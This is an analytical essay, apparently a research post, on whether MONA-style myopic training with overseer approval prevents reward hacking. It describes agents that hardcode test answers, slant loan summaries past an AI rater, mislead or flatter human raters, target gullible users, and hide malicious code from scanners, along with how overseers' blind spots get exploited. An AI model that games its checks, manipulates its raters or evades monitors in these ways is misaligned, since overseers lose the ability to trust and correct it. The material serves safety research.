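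Lindner expected a human expert's value function to rate move 37 low because the move is so unlike human play. Filan agreed that a 5-dan amateur's would, since such a player is strong but well below professional level, but he thought one of the best players of 2016 might have rated it highly. He granted, though, that the experts who saw the move did not think it clearly correct and remained somewhat sceptical.

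That concession matters because a MONA agent learns the move that experts rank first, and experts can consider a move playable without ranking it first. If they rate an orthodox alternative slightly higher, the agent plays that instead and loses the difference in value between the two.

More effort by the overseer could change the ranking. Lindner suggested having a team of experts debate the move at length. Training need not happen in real time, so the experts could take days, and Farquhar and colleagues would allow tournaments or whole research projects to support a rating. The agent could also explain what the move is for, but that would give it a new way to mislead its overseers. With such help, Filan's ten moves of lookahead seem feasible. Some moves will still be too hard for any such panel to evaluate, and Lindner accepts that a MONA agent would not learn them.

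In Go, giving up winning moves that baffle the overseer is a pure loss, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. For most tasks the measured reward may be wrong, so a baffling action with a high score may be a discovery, or it may lead to a situation where the reward no longer matches what people want. Farquhar and colleagues do not assume that humans can tell which. A MONA agent gives up both kinds of action. Lindner expects such an agent to get well beyond human level, far enough to be useful for work such as alignment research, but he does not claim that it could match the best that ordinary reinforcement learning might achieve with luck or a well-specified reward.

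Filan proposed training a program like AlphaGo with MONA, using the value function of a 5-dan amateur (or of a Go program of that strength) as the overseer's approval. By Theorem C.4, an ideally trained agent would play at least as well as the amateur, and the experiment could help show how much better it would play. Lindner liked the proposal and thought outside researchers could feasibly carry it out now that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist.

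## When the overseer foresees the result but not how it comes about

In Go, looking ten moves further ahead can only improve a rating, because a win counts the same however it comes about. In most other work, how a result comes about also matters. An overseer may foresee the *result* of an action, such as a profitable year, without foreseeing the *route*, the steps that lead to it. For example, an investor may correctly expect a company to report high profits without knowing that it will falsify its accounts.

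Filan worked out with Lindner what this means for MONA. In one of his examples, an AI sets up a corporate structure that looks likely to make a lot of money, but only because "some sketchy stuff happens" along the way. To fill in the story, suppose the agent can found either an ordinary company or a chain of companies that will later book sham sales to one another. Overseers rate the ordinary company at 6. (All the ratings are invented.)

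| What the overseer foresees about the chain | Approval of the chain | What a MONA agent learns to found |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the profits nor the sham sales | 5 | The ordinary company |
| The profits but not the sham sales | 8 | The chain |
| Both the profits and the sham sales | 1 | The ordinary company |

Only an overseer who foresees the profits but not how the plan produces them trains the agent to carry it out. An overseer who foresees neither marks the plan down a little because it looks like pointless paperwork, and one who foresees both rejects it. Filan compared this to an internet joke in which the fool and the sage agree and the person of average intelligence gets it wrong.

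The overseer must foresee the route and also recognize what is wrong with it. An overseer who foresees the sales between the companies but mistakes them for genuine trade will still give the chain an 8.

Better forecasts can therefore make a safe overseer dangerous. If designers give an ignorant overseer accurate profit forecasts but don't help her understand where the profits come from, her rating of the chain rises from 5 to 8.

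### How often overseers foresee only the result

Lindner accepted the pattern but thought that overseers would rarely foresee only the result. Such an overseer would have to be very good at predicting the future and still not realize that the path to the result is bad, and Lindner couldn't think of a good story in which that happens. He granted one exception, an overseer who relies on a prediction market.

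Filan suggested another case, in which the AI launches an "opaque optimizer". This might be a computer program, a corporation, or a person with instructions. The overseer reads the specification, finds it sound, and correctly concludes that the optimizer will achieve it. But she can't foresee how, so she misses that it will use bad means. She could refuse to approve of any action that creates an optimizer, but it is hard to notice when an agent is creating one. Filan said that even talking with your friends is sort of making an optimizer.

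Lindner did not dispute the example. He said that the overseer gives the outcome reward in advance when she approves the specification, because she is declaring that whatever scores well on it is good. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal, and said he didn't think the team had a general answer.

The example counts against Lindner's view that such cases are rare, because people delegate in this way all the time. A manager who hires a firm with a good record expects good work without knowing how the firm will do it. People can also use track records and statistical forecasts to predict what will happen without learning how. Lindner's view is more plausible for an overseer who forecasts by imagining each step in turn, since she has to work out the steps to reach the result. Designers could ask overseers to approve only of results they can trace step by step, though the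 agent would then never learn useful plans that nobody can trace.

### The novel and the chemical

Filan had started this part of the interview with an example that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave in 2020. An agent learns to write bestselling novels. Its developers let it write only one paragraph per step, to avoid giving it an incentive to manipulate them. The agent plans a whole book that contains pro-AI propaganda, and submits the first paragraph. To judge that paragraph, the overseer predicts the ones that will follow, so she reads the propaganda in her own forecast. It influences her, she rates the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces the habit of planning such books.

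Filan's retelling included a variant in which the overseer wants a book that sells and sees that this one will, but doesn't quite realize that it contains propaganda. This overseer foresees only the result, whereas Ngo's overseer foresees in full how the result comes about, and that process itself corrupts her judgment.

Ngo anticipated the reply that an overseer could predict that the book will contain propaganda without predicting its wording. He answered that she then wouldn't know whether the propaganda helps make the book a bestseller, and would have to analyse it closely to find out. If her forecasts are too coarse to reproduce the propaganda, they are also too coarse to reward any other plan that depends on such detail. For example, an overseer who trains an agent to build a rocket must know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket needs, or she can't approve of making them. Ngo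 thinks engineering plans are generally more fragile than persuasion, so he doubts that forecasts detailed enough for rockets would be too vague to reproduce propaganda.

An overseer who cares only about sales does face this dilemma. But an overseer who objects to propaganda can reject the plan as soon as she knows it contains propaganda, and a one-line description of propaganda doesn't persuade anyone. She needs less foresight to reject such a plan than to be persuaded by it, as long as her approval is allowed to depend on the method as well as the result.

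Lindner conceded that the policy with the highest approval could still be a multi-step hack. But Ngo's novelist already plans ahead and wants to mislead its overseer, and Lindner thinks that training through small improvements in approval is much less likely to produce such an agent.

Filan then gave an example, which he called really unrealistic, of an agent that has no plan. An AI makes chemicals and a human overseer judges them. By accident, one batch is mildly neurotoxic in a way that feels good. The overseer imagines trying it, foresees that he'll be a little woozy and give it a thumbs up, takes that as a good sign, and gives it a thumbs up now. Training then favours slightly more intoxicating batches, and each small change in that direction earns more approval.

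Lindner had no objection to this within the story, but he asked how likely it is that an action which earns approval now just happens to prepare a later hack. Filan replied that the overseer approved of the batch *because* it prepared the hack. Theorem 3.1, the MONA paper's result about incentives, still holds, since the agent gains nothing from later states. But the overseer has looked ahead to those states and included their apparent value in the rating.

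The overseer's mistake is to treat his future approval as evidence that things went well, even though he forecasts that he will be intoxicated when he gives it. Lindner later pointed out that forecasting has an advantage here, because people who watch a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be suspicious, whereas people who rate only at the end have already taken it. Filan answered that people would also be suspicious of an unusual business plan that the simulator predicts will do well, so the agent might do worse at business.

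### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's novel illustrates a more general argument, which we can set out in four premises:

1. To train an agent that is competitive at long tasks, the overseer must approve actions according to how much she predicts they will contribute to valuable outcomes.
2. For every approval function there is an equivalent reward function, under which ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best policy.
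3. Power helps with reaching most outcomes, so an overseer who predicts well will approve of steps that gain it.
4. If the overseer would notice and object to some way of gaining power, a reward function could penalize it equally well.

Ngo concludes that approval based on predicted consequences rewards the same power-seeking as ordinary training does. It also makes the overseer's job harder. When an agent sends an email, she must decide immediately how good the email was, whereas in ordinary training she can give it a zero and reward the agent when the reply arrives.

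The equivalence is a short piece of algebra. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. Ngo's equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

The reward is the approval of the action minus the discounted best approval available in the next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. If we replace both values with $M$ and solve for the reward, we get this formula.

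We can check it on the two companies, using $\gamma=0.9$ and the overseer who foresees only the profits. In the second step, an ordinary company can trade or wait, and the chain can book sham sales or dissolve itself. This step is the last, so its reward equals the approval.

| State | Action | Approval $M$ | Equivalent reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Found the ordinary company | 6 | 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 |
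| Start | Found the chain | 8 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
| Ordinary company | Trade | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary company | Wait | 2 | 2 |
| Chain | Book sham sales | 10 | 10 |
| Chain | Dissolve it | 1 | 1 |

A MONA agent founds the chain, because that step has an approval of 8 and founding the ordinary company has an approval of 6. It then books the sham sales. An ordinary agent adds up the equivalent rewards, with the second step's reward multiplied by 0.9. The ordinary company followed by trade gives 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, and the chain followed by sham sales gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. These totals equal the approvals of the two first steps, so both agents choose the same plan.

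The conversion also works for an overseer who isn't fooled. If she foresees neither the profits nor the sham sales and rates the chain at 5, while the other ratings stay the same, the equivalent reward for founding the chain becomes 5 − 9 = −4. The total for the fraudulent plan is then −4 + 9 = 5, and the ordinary agent founds the ordinary company. The conversion therefore preserves the overseer's ranking of the actions, whether that ranking is good or bad, and can't show that approval favours power-seeking.

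One reply in the discussion of Ngo's argument made this point by supposing that the approval of every action is a random number between 0 and 1. An equivalent reward exists for this approval too, but nobody would infer that an agent following random scores will seek power. Another reply noted that the equivalence fails if rewards may depend only on outcomes. An honest action and a dishonest one can lead to the same state. An overseer can rate them differently, but a reward that depends only on the resulting state must be the same for both.

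The conversion also doesn't support the claim that a reward could penalize unwanted power equally well. To discourage the chain, the equivalent reward had to subtract exactly 4 points for founding it, and whoever sets that penalty has to know how much the sham sales will bring in later. Suppose instead that both methods use the same first-step ratings, 6 for the company and 5 for the chain, and that second-step profits are 5 for the company and 10 for the chain. Ordinary training adds the discounted profits to the ratings, which gives 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 for the company and 5 + 9 = 14 for the chain, so the agent learns to found the chain. MONA uses only the first-step ratings, so the agent learns to found the company. For ordinary training to avoid the chain, the overseer would have to rate it more than 4.5 points below the company, and she can't know this without foreseeing the profits.

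Ngo notes that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process. If some action raises the feedback in certain states, an ordinary agent learns to steer towards those states, while a myopic agent shouldn't systematically seek them out. Ngo doubts that this matters much for tampering with the training code, since an agent is very unlikely to discover how to do that by chance. He takes manipulating human raters more seriously, because an agent can get better at it gradually. But he leans towards thinking that a competitive myopic agent would have the same problem, for the reason he gives in the story of the novel.

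He also argues that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the present, since planning ahead is a good way to find the action that will get the highest approval. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise separates myopic cognition from myopic training. It also lists several ways in which a limited time horizon fails to prevent deception, even though it ought to if deception means giving up reward now for more reward later.

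### Do small errors stay small?

Shah defended myopic training on other grounds, arguing that small errors in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome the best-scoring one, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. Under most simple reward functions, an agent scores higher by gaining power first, but an overseer would almost never approve of this unless they believed it was right.

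Ngo asked Shah to imagine one agent rewarded for collecting berries and another whose overseer approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries. Ngo thought both agents would learn to gain power. Shah answered that an overseer who saw her agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. He also cited a well-known agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles because the automated score rewarded it. A human would not have approved of those moves. Shah admitted that a human giving the rewards would basically have prevented this too, so his remaining claim was that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

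If no step's reward is ever wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the earlier limit of $2\varepsilon T$ on the agent's loss also holds in ordinary training, so approval has no advantage when errors are small everywhere. Shah's claim must therefore be about the errors people actually make, which are often large but confined to situations they did not think of. Ordinary training rewards an agent for travelling many steps to reach such a situation, while myopic training does so only if the overseer approves of the steps on the way.

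Ngo replied that it makes little sense to measure an error by the number of situations it affects. A small mistake in how the overseer arrives at her ratings can distort many of them. If she wrongly believes that some later state is wonderful, she will overrate every action that leads to it. The overseer who misses the sham sales makes one mistake of this kind, and it raises her rating of the chain from 1 to 8.

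Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that it takes more than one bad rating to produce a dangerous policy. He compared an agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of whether he has a fun day with one that maximizes his approval of each action. He approves of an action if he thinks it will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first agent to take over the world. For the second to do so, many more or less independent judgments would have to add up to a dangerous policy. He thought this quite possible but wasn't convinced.

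Ngo denied that the judgments are independent, since the overseer asks the same question about every action, whether it will lead to a fun adventure. Suppose a dangerous plan takes ten steps and the overseer has a one in ten chance of overrating each step. She approves the whole plan one time in ten billion if the errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all come from the same mistaken belief. An overseer who foresees only the result is close to the second case, because the same hidden fraud makes the incorporation papers, the bank accounts and the contracts all look profitable. Turner's point is stronger for overseers whose errors come from many unrelated sources.

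Shah thought his main disagreement with Ngo was over whether people can give approval without estimating how good the consequences are, and Ngo broadly agreed that it was. Ngo believed that people think in terms of outcomes by default. In Shah's experience, they mostly follow habits and heuristics, and predict consequences only when something is new. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they usually work out the outcomes first. An overseer with such habits would reject sham sales even if she foresaw that they would be profitable and that nobody would find out. But Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to judge by consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation by using AI to keep the overseer ahead of the agent.

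Ngo's conversion therefore still works, and a weaker form of his first premise still holds, because somebody has to predict which actions will turn out well. Shah made the same point, noting that nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. The premise about power holds for overseers who judge only by results, but not for those who also judge and understand how the results come about. The premise that rewards could penalize power equally well is false when an overseer finds a step odd without foreseeing what it will gain. It is more plausible when she recognizes the whole scheme, and Ngo is right that a careful overseer could then penalize the scheme in ordinary training too.

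### A path that looks best at every step

Even an overseer who never foresees a result without also foreseeing how it comes about can train an agent that finds a multi-step hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues admit this in an appendix section called "No Guarantees", and the numbers in their small decision problem help show how it can happen.

The problem has three steps, and the agent's only choice is at the start, between an upper and a lower path. The upper path has a total reward of 91 and the lower one −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path would give these totals. An agent that looks only at the first step compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path.

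Now suppose that the 100 at the end of the upper path comes from a reward hack. The agent that looks one step ahead reaches it because it takes the upper path for the single point at the start, while the agent that looks two steps ahead misses it. A shorter horizon therefore doesn't always mean fewer hacks. An agent that looks $M$ steps ahead can carry out a hack longer than $M$ steps if the preparation happens to earn reward within its horizon. After the preparation, the rest of the hack may be short enough for the agent to find.

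The same thing could happen with the chain of companies. Suppose the overseer foresees neither profits nor sham sales, but rates the chain at 7 because it would lower the company's taxes, and the agent founds it. In the next step, sham sales bring the highest immediate reward, so the agent learns to book them. The two choices add up to a fraud that nobody planned, even though each was the best available by the ratings of its step.

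Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidents to be rare. That is reasonable for the overseer who was thinking about taxes, because her reason for approving had nothing to do with the fraud, and most tax arrangements don't lead to fraud. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an overseer who approves of the chain because she foresees its profits. She will give the highest ratings to whichever structures the agent might propose with the highest forecast profits, and these may well include the fraudulent ones.

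## Resisting manipulation within a single action

The overseers described so far made mistakes on their own, but an agent can also cause an overseer's mistakes. *Manipulation within one action* happens when something in the action or its explanation raises the overseer's approval without making the action more useful. The agent gets the higher approval immediately, so this is a form of single-step reward hacking.

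Suppose an agent has to recommend a supplier of brake parts. Supplier A is the better choice, but the agent recommends B and the overseer approves. If nobody could have known that B was about to go bankrupt, she made an honest error, which she would have made no matter who wrote the recommendation. If the agent filled three pages with certificates that have nothing to do with brakes, and these persuaded her to approve, the agent manipulated her.

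Flattery is a narrower kind of manipulation that works through praise or agreement. For example, the agent might recommend B because the overseer said last week that she likes B. An overseer who is immune to flattery may still fall for the certificates. (Showing raters a simulated outcome first may reduce flattery, but it conflicts with the independence from outcomes that MONA needs.)

An agent can also interfere with the rating channel, which changes the recorded rating without changing the overseer's mind. For example, its recommendation might contain hidden code that makes the rating form enter full marks. The overseer's good judgment can't prevent this, so developers have to secure the software. Myopic training removes the agent's incentive to plant code that changes only later ratings, but not its incentive to change the current one.

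### Why the incentive survives myopic training

Training reinforces actions that get higher ratings, whether they are better or only look better. This is why approval is still among the things an agent has an incentive to control under Theorem 3.1.

MONA makes the problem worse in one respect. Suppose the overseer rates the recommendation of A at 7 and the padded recommendation of B at 8, and the parts then earn a measured reward of 5 if they come from A and 1 if they come from B. Ordinary training adds the rating and the reward, which gives 12 for A and 9 for B, so the agent learns to recommend A. MONA uses only the ratings, so the agent learns to recommend B. Later rewards can correct the mistake of an overseer who was fooled, as long as the measurement is sound and the agent hasn't tampered with it. A developer who adopts MONA gives up this correction to remove the incentive to tamper.

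### How selection finds the overseer's errors

Training can favour manipulation even if the agent never intends any. Suppose the agent produces $n$ actions that are all equally good, and the overseer rates each at its true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Her ratings are right on average, but the action with the highest rating is the one with the largest error in its favour. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overrating of that action is

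$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The factor $n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the density for one of the $n$ errors being at $x$ and the rest below it.

The last column of this table assumes a different kind of error, in which one action in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 points to approval and nothing to usefulness.

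| Candidate actions | Expected overrating of the top-rated one | Chance that at least one contains the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 63% |

If $\sigma$ is one point on a ten-point scale, the top-rated of a thousand equally good actions is overrated by more than three points. The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates $n$ and never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is $5.3\sigma$ for a million candidates.

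Ordinary noise is less harmful when actions differ in quality. If rating errors and true values are both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$, then error accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the top-rated action's lead over the average. With $\sigma=\tau=1$ and a hundred candidates, the top rating is about 3.5 points above average, and half of that lead comes from higher true value. Selection therefore still improves the agent, though by less than the difference in ratings.

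Rare, large errors in the overseer's ratings are more dangerous than small, frequent ones. If one action in a thousand contains a trick that fools the overseer, that action will nearly always get the highest rating, although on average it is no better than an action picked at random. Training then makes similar actions more common, so the trick soon appears in far more than one action in a thousand.

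Errors that recur whenever an action has a certain feature are more worrying than random errors, which mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. If an overseer always gives half a point too much for confident wording, the agent will learn to sound confident. Approval models are especially vulnerable because a fixed model tends to repeat the same error whenever the same feature appears.

Overseers can't rely on catching an agent plotting to mislead. An agent may have learned a misleading style only because that style earned high ratings, in which case its reasoning may contain nothing about misleading anyone.

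### Is one step easier to police?

Lindner told Filan that an agent has "less attack surface" in a single step than in ten. If the agent has 20 options at each step, an overseer who judges one step must worry about 20 possible actions. Ten steps allow $20^{10}$ sequences, or about 10 trillion.

This calculation suits an agent that clicks buttons. But a single step can also be an essay, and a 300-word text with only 20 plausible choices for each word has about $10^{390}$ possible versions. A long text can contain an entire misleading argument, with a false premise on the first page, a chart that seems to confirm it on the second, and a conclusion that depends on both. Dividing a task into steps makes it easier to oversee only if each step contains little.

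Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a sequence of steps is harder to evaluate than a single step of the same length, because the agent can adapt to the environment's response after each step. This is plausible, since the overseer can at least read all of a finished text. They also acknowledge that very long or consequential single steps are very hard to evaluate.

An overseer who starts from a situation she understands and rates each step can give low ratings to the first steps away from it. This works for a robot or a web browser, but a long program or proof can go from familiar to incomprehensible in a single step. The overseer then needs to be willing to give a low rating to work she can't follow, even though it may be good.

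One step usually does less damage than many, but some single steps do a great deal. Emailing a customer database to a stranger, for example, takes one step and cannot be undone. Developers can have the overseer rate each action before it happens, so that a bad rating prevents the damage. This does not protect her from manipulation that takes effect while she reads the proposed action.

### How large a step may be

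Farquhar and colleagues argue that a step should be no larger than what the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Lindner likewise recommends the largest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which nobody could recover.

The second limit matters even if the overseer is good. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money using a computer and discovers it can send phishing emails containing ransomware. The developers scan outgoing code and penalize the agent for anything malicious. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because it would still be rewarded for the ransom. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent would not learn this, since compressing the code does not make a step look more useful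 to the overseer.

Their argument depends on the size of the step. If each email is one step, the ransom arrives later and adds nothing to the email's rating. But if one step is a month of work, rated partly by that month's income, the emails, the compression and the ransom all fall within it. MONA then no longer separates the crime from its reward, so the agent has the same incentive to hide the code as under ordinary training.

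A long step may be safe if the agent is weak. For agents far more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues warn that the requirement may be severe and that the safe size is uncertain. Lindner proposes working out how an agent might do harm within a given time and testing how well overseers evaluate steps of different lengths. He expects that arguments can show steps up to some size to be safe, and that for a range of larger steps developers will have only test results to rely on.

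Filan asked how long an AI needs to corrupt its oversight, and observed that for problems like sycophancy the answer is "not very long". An AI can flatter someone in one sentence, so any step long enough to be useful is also long enough for flattery. Smaller steps limit how much harm an overseer can approve at once, but they don't make her harder to manipulate. If she overrates the same kind of harmless-looking step a hundred times, the effects can still add up.

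### The programs that listed the answers

The MONA team found one single-step hack in its own experiments. In the Test-driven Development experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. Such a program could get full marks without solving the problem, though it deceived no person because the scoring was automatic. Lindner told Filan that for some reason this hack happened more often under ordinary training than under MONA.

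The team stopped it with the penalty of 0.002 per character of code. Suppose that an honest program has 100 characters and a program that lists ten answers has 350, and that both pass every test. The honest program scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the list scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. (The lengths are illustrative, but both penalties are within the typical range that Farquhar and colleagues report.)

On a harder problem, the agent's honest program might pass only four of ten tests. It would then score 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the list of answers would score higher despite the penalty. The penalty works only while the agent can solve most of the problem honestly, so the hack might return if a developer made the problems harder.

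A penalty meant to fix a single-step hack can also encourage a multi-step one. The team thinks the penalty probably made the cheat of using trivial tests worse under ordinary training, because such tests allow shorter programs.

The episode supports the team's view that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix, but it was an easy case. Anyone who reads Python can see that a program just lists answers, and such programs happen to be long. Misleading arguments have no equally reliable sign. A length penalty would discourage padding, but it would also discourage an honest agent from mentioning exceptions and doubts the overseer needs to know.

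### Letting the agent explain itself

An overseer who doesn't understand an action could ask the agent what it is for. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

Suppose the agent can choose between a sound plan that looks strange and a flawed plan that looks familiar. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sound but strange plan | Flawed but familiar plan |
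|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | 6 |
| Rating without an explanation | 5 | 7 |
| Rating with an honest explanation | 9 | 6 |
| Rating with the most persuasive explanation | 9 | 10 |

Without explanations, the overseer trains the agent to choose the flawed plan. Honest explanations would correct her mistake. But training rewards explanations that raise her ratings, so the agent gradually learns to give the most persuasive explanation it can find. In this example, the agent goes back to the flawed plan, and the overseer now also believes she understands it.

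Explanations that inform the overseer at the start of training must therefore still inform her after the agent has had a lot of practice at persuading her. The best case for a good action has to remain more convincing than the best case for a bad one. This is realistic in some fields. An engineer can recompute the load calculation in the explanation of a bridge design and find an error, however persuasive the explanation is. In other fields the overseer has little to check, as when an agent explains why a marketing campaign will appeal to teenagers.

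Overseers can lower the risk of being manipulated by insisting on claims they can check and ignoring the rest. They could also have a second AI criticize the agent's explanation or argue the other side. Banning explanations would not eliminate persuasion, because an agent can also put persuasive content in the action itself, such as in a program's comments or an email's wording.

### How often people approve of the wrong thing

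The closest test of this assumption is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resembles MONA because it usually optimizes one response at a time. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

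The setting matched MONA's in the most important respect, since each answer was a single action that a person had to judge without seeing its consequences. An overseer in a hurry should expect similar results. MONA lets overseers take days, which should help, but they have to judge how useful an action will be later, which is usually harder than judging whether an answer is correct now. The study does not show which difference matters more.

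An agent can also learn to manipulate only the overseers who are easy to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly towards everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have seen mostly good behaviour.

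The researchers chose how gullible the simulated users were, so the study can show how training changes an agent's behavior toward a vulnerable minority, but not how many real overseers are vulnerable. The users also rated conversations they had taken part in, whereas an overseer can often judge an action from outside. Still, the result gives developers who employ many raters a reason to keep the agent from knowing which of them will rate it. If the agent can't tell raters apart, a trick that works on 2% of them raises its average rating only if it gains more from those few than it loses with the rest.

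### Persuasion by current systems

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems with experts in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

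This effect is large compared with the rating differences that can decide what a MONA agent learns. In the earlier illustration, a rater gave varied tests 0.95 and repeated tests 0.90, a gap of five points on a 100-point scale. An agent that could raise the rating of its repeated tests by thirteen points would get them rated above the varied ones.

But overseers differ from these participants. The participants were members of the public with no duty to look for mistakes, and they discussed political questions that have no established right answers. Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons. An overseer knows that the agent gains from her approval, and she can look things up. Knowledge seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

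The AI systems also had several turns to respond to what a participant said, while an agent that attaches an explanation to its action gets only one. But that explanation can be as long as all of the AI's replies in a typical conversation, which had six turns and averaged 294 words per reply, for a total of fewer than 1,800 words.

The length of the replies probably explains much of the AI's advantage. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' message length and pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had trained with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The limit reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims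 did.

That supports limiting the length of explanations, but the restricted AI still matched the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. The limit brought it down to the level of a human expert and did not make it harmless. The researchers also limited length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much a limit on length would add for an overseer who already has some protection against speed because she reads at her own pace.

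Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a problem for overseers who judge an explanation's honesty by impression. It is weaker evidence about overseers who check each claim, which is practical for 12 claims but tedious for 37.

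It is unclear whether knowing its overseer helps an agent manipulate her. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), earlier studies disagree about how much tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. One found that tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile made them significantly more persuasive, while large experiments found that tailoring had only small effects and that the density of facts mattered more. If the large experiments are right, hiding the overseer's identity will not protect her much against an agent that presents many facts.

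When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A MONA overseer could use this by waiting before she rates an action. But she might also forget the good reasons for the action, and she must not learn how it turned out while she waits.

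### What AI raters miss

AI models don't get tired or hurried, but they make other errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AI judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. The judges often accepted "answers" that were only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only such phrases. This is the rare, large error from the selection argument, though no human rater would have made it. Adding empty answers marked as wrong to a judge's training data largely fixed the problem, but developers can do this only for tricks they know about.

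Under ordinary training, the agent in MONA's Loan Applications experiment learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, a subtler signal that the AI rater missed. The rater was told to think step by step and then score each summary from 0 to 10 for any hint of nationality, but its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the summary described as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little disposable income she had. The agent then tended to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, which earned it more reward on this data.

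In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the rater rewarded hints of nationality. The agent still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it through tone, so it had not learned to do this to get past the rater. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality from the start. The rater therefore missed the slant even though the agent had not been trained to hide it from this rater in particular.

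The MONA agent did not learn the slant, because it helps only in the second step, when the agent makes its decision. An agent that could benefit from a slanted text within one step would have had an incentive to write one, and this rater would not have stopped it, because each summary was defensible by itself. The researchers exposed the bias by changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications and comparing the results, which a rater who sees only one action at a time cannot do.

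## Keeping approval independent of what the agent brings about

The AI rater in the loan experiment missed the slant in the summaries partly because it read one summary at a time and never learned what happened to the applicants. MONA rules out the obvious remedy of showing raters the decisions, because an agent whose ratings depend on later events gains from controlling those events.

### What a rating may depend on

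Approval of an action has *outcome independence* if no causal path leads from the action to the approval through the action's actual outcomes. In the diagram behind Theorem 3.1, this means that no path reaches the approval through a later state.

Designers would test whether an overseer's approval is independent of outcomes by holding fixed the action and everything she knew when the agent took it, and changing only what happened next. Her rating should stay the same. An engineer who rates a bridge design on the day she receives it passes this test, whether or not the bridge later collapses, but she fails if she waits to see how the bridge holds up over its first winter before rating it.

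The condition is about causes, not correlation. A good weather forecast agrees with the weather, but Tuesday's rain doesn't cause Monday's forecast. An overseer's ratings can likewise match the results closely, as long as she works them out from what she knew beforehand. (Knowledge from earlier episodes is a separate problem, since the agent may have influenced those too.)

The surest way to judge an action is to look at what it did, so outcome independence usually costs accuracy. Suppose an agent first sets up how an online shop counts its orders, and then runs an advertising campaign. The overseer rates the first step by the number of orders she thinks it will lead to. (The numbers are invented.)

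| First step | Real orders | Recorded orders | Rating beforehand | Rating after seeing the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each order once | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Count each order twice, then advertise carelessly | 60 | 120 | 50 | 120 |

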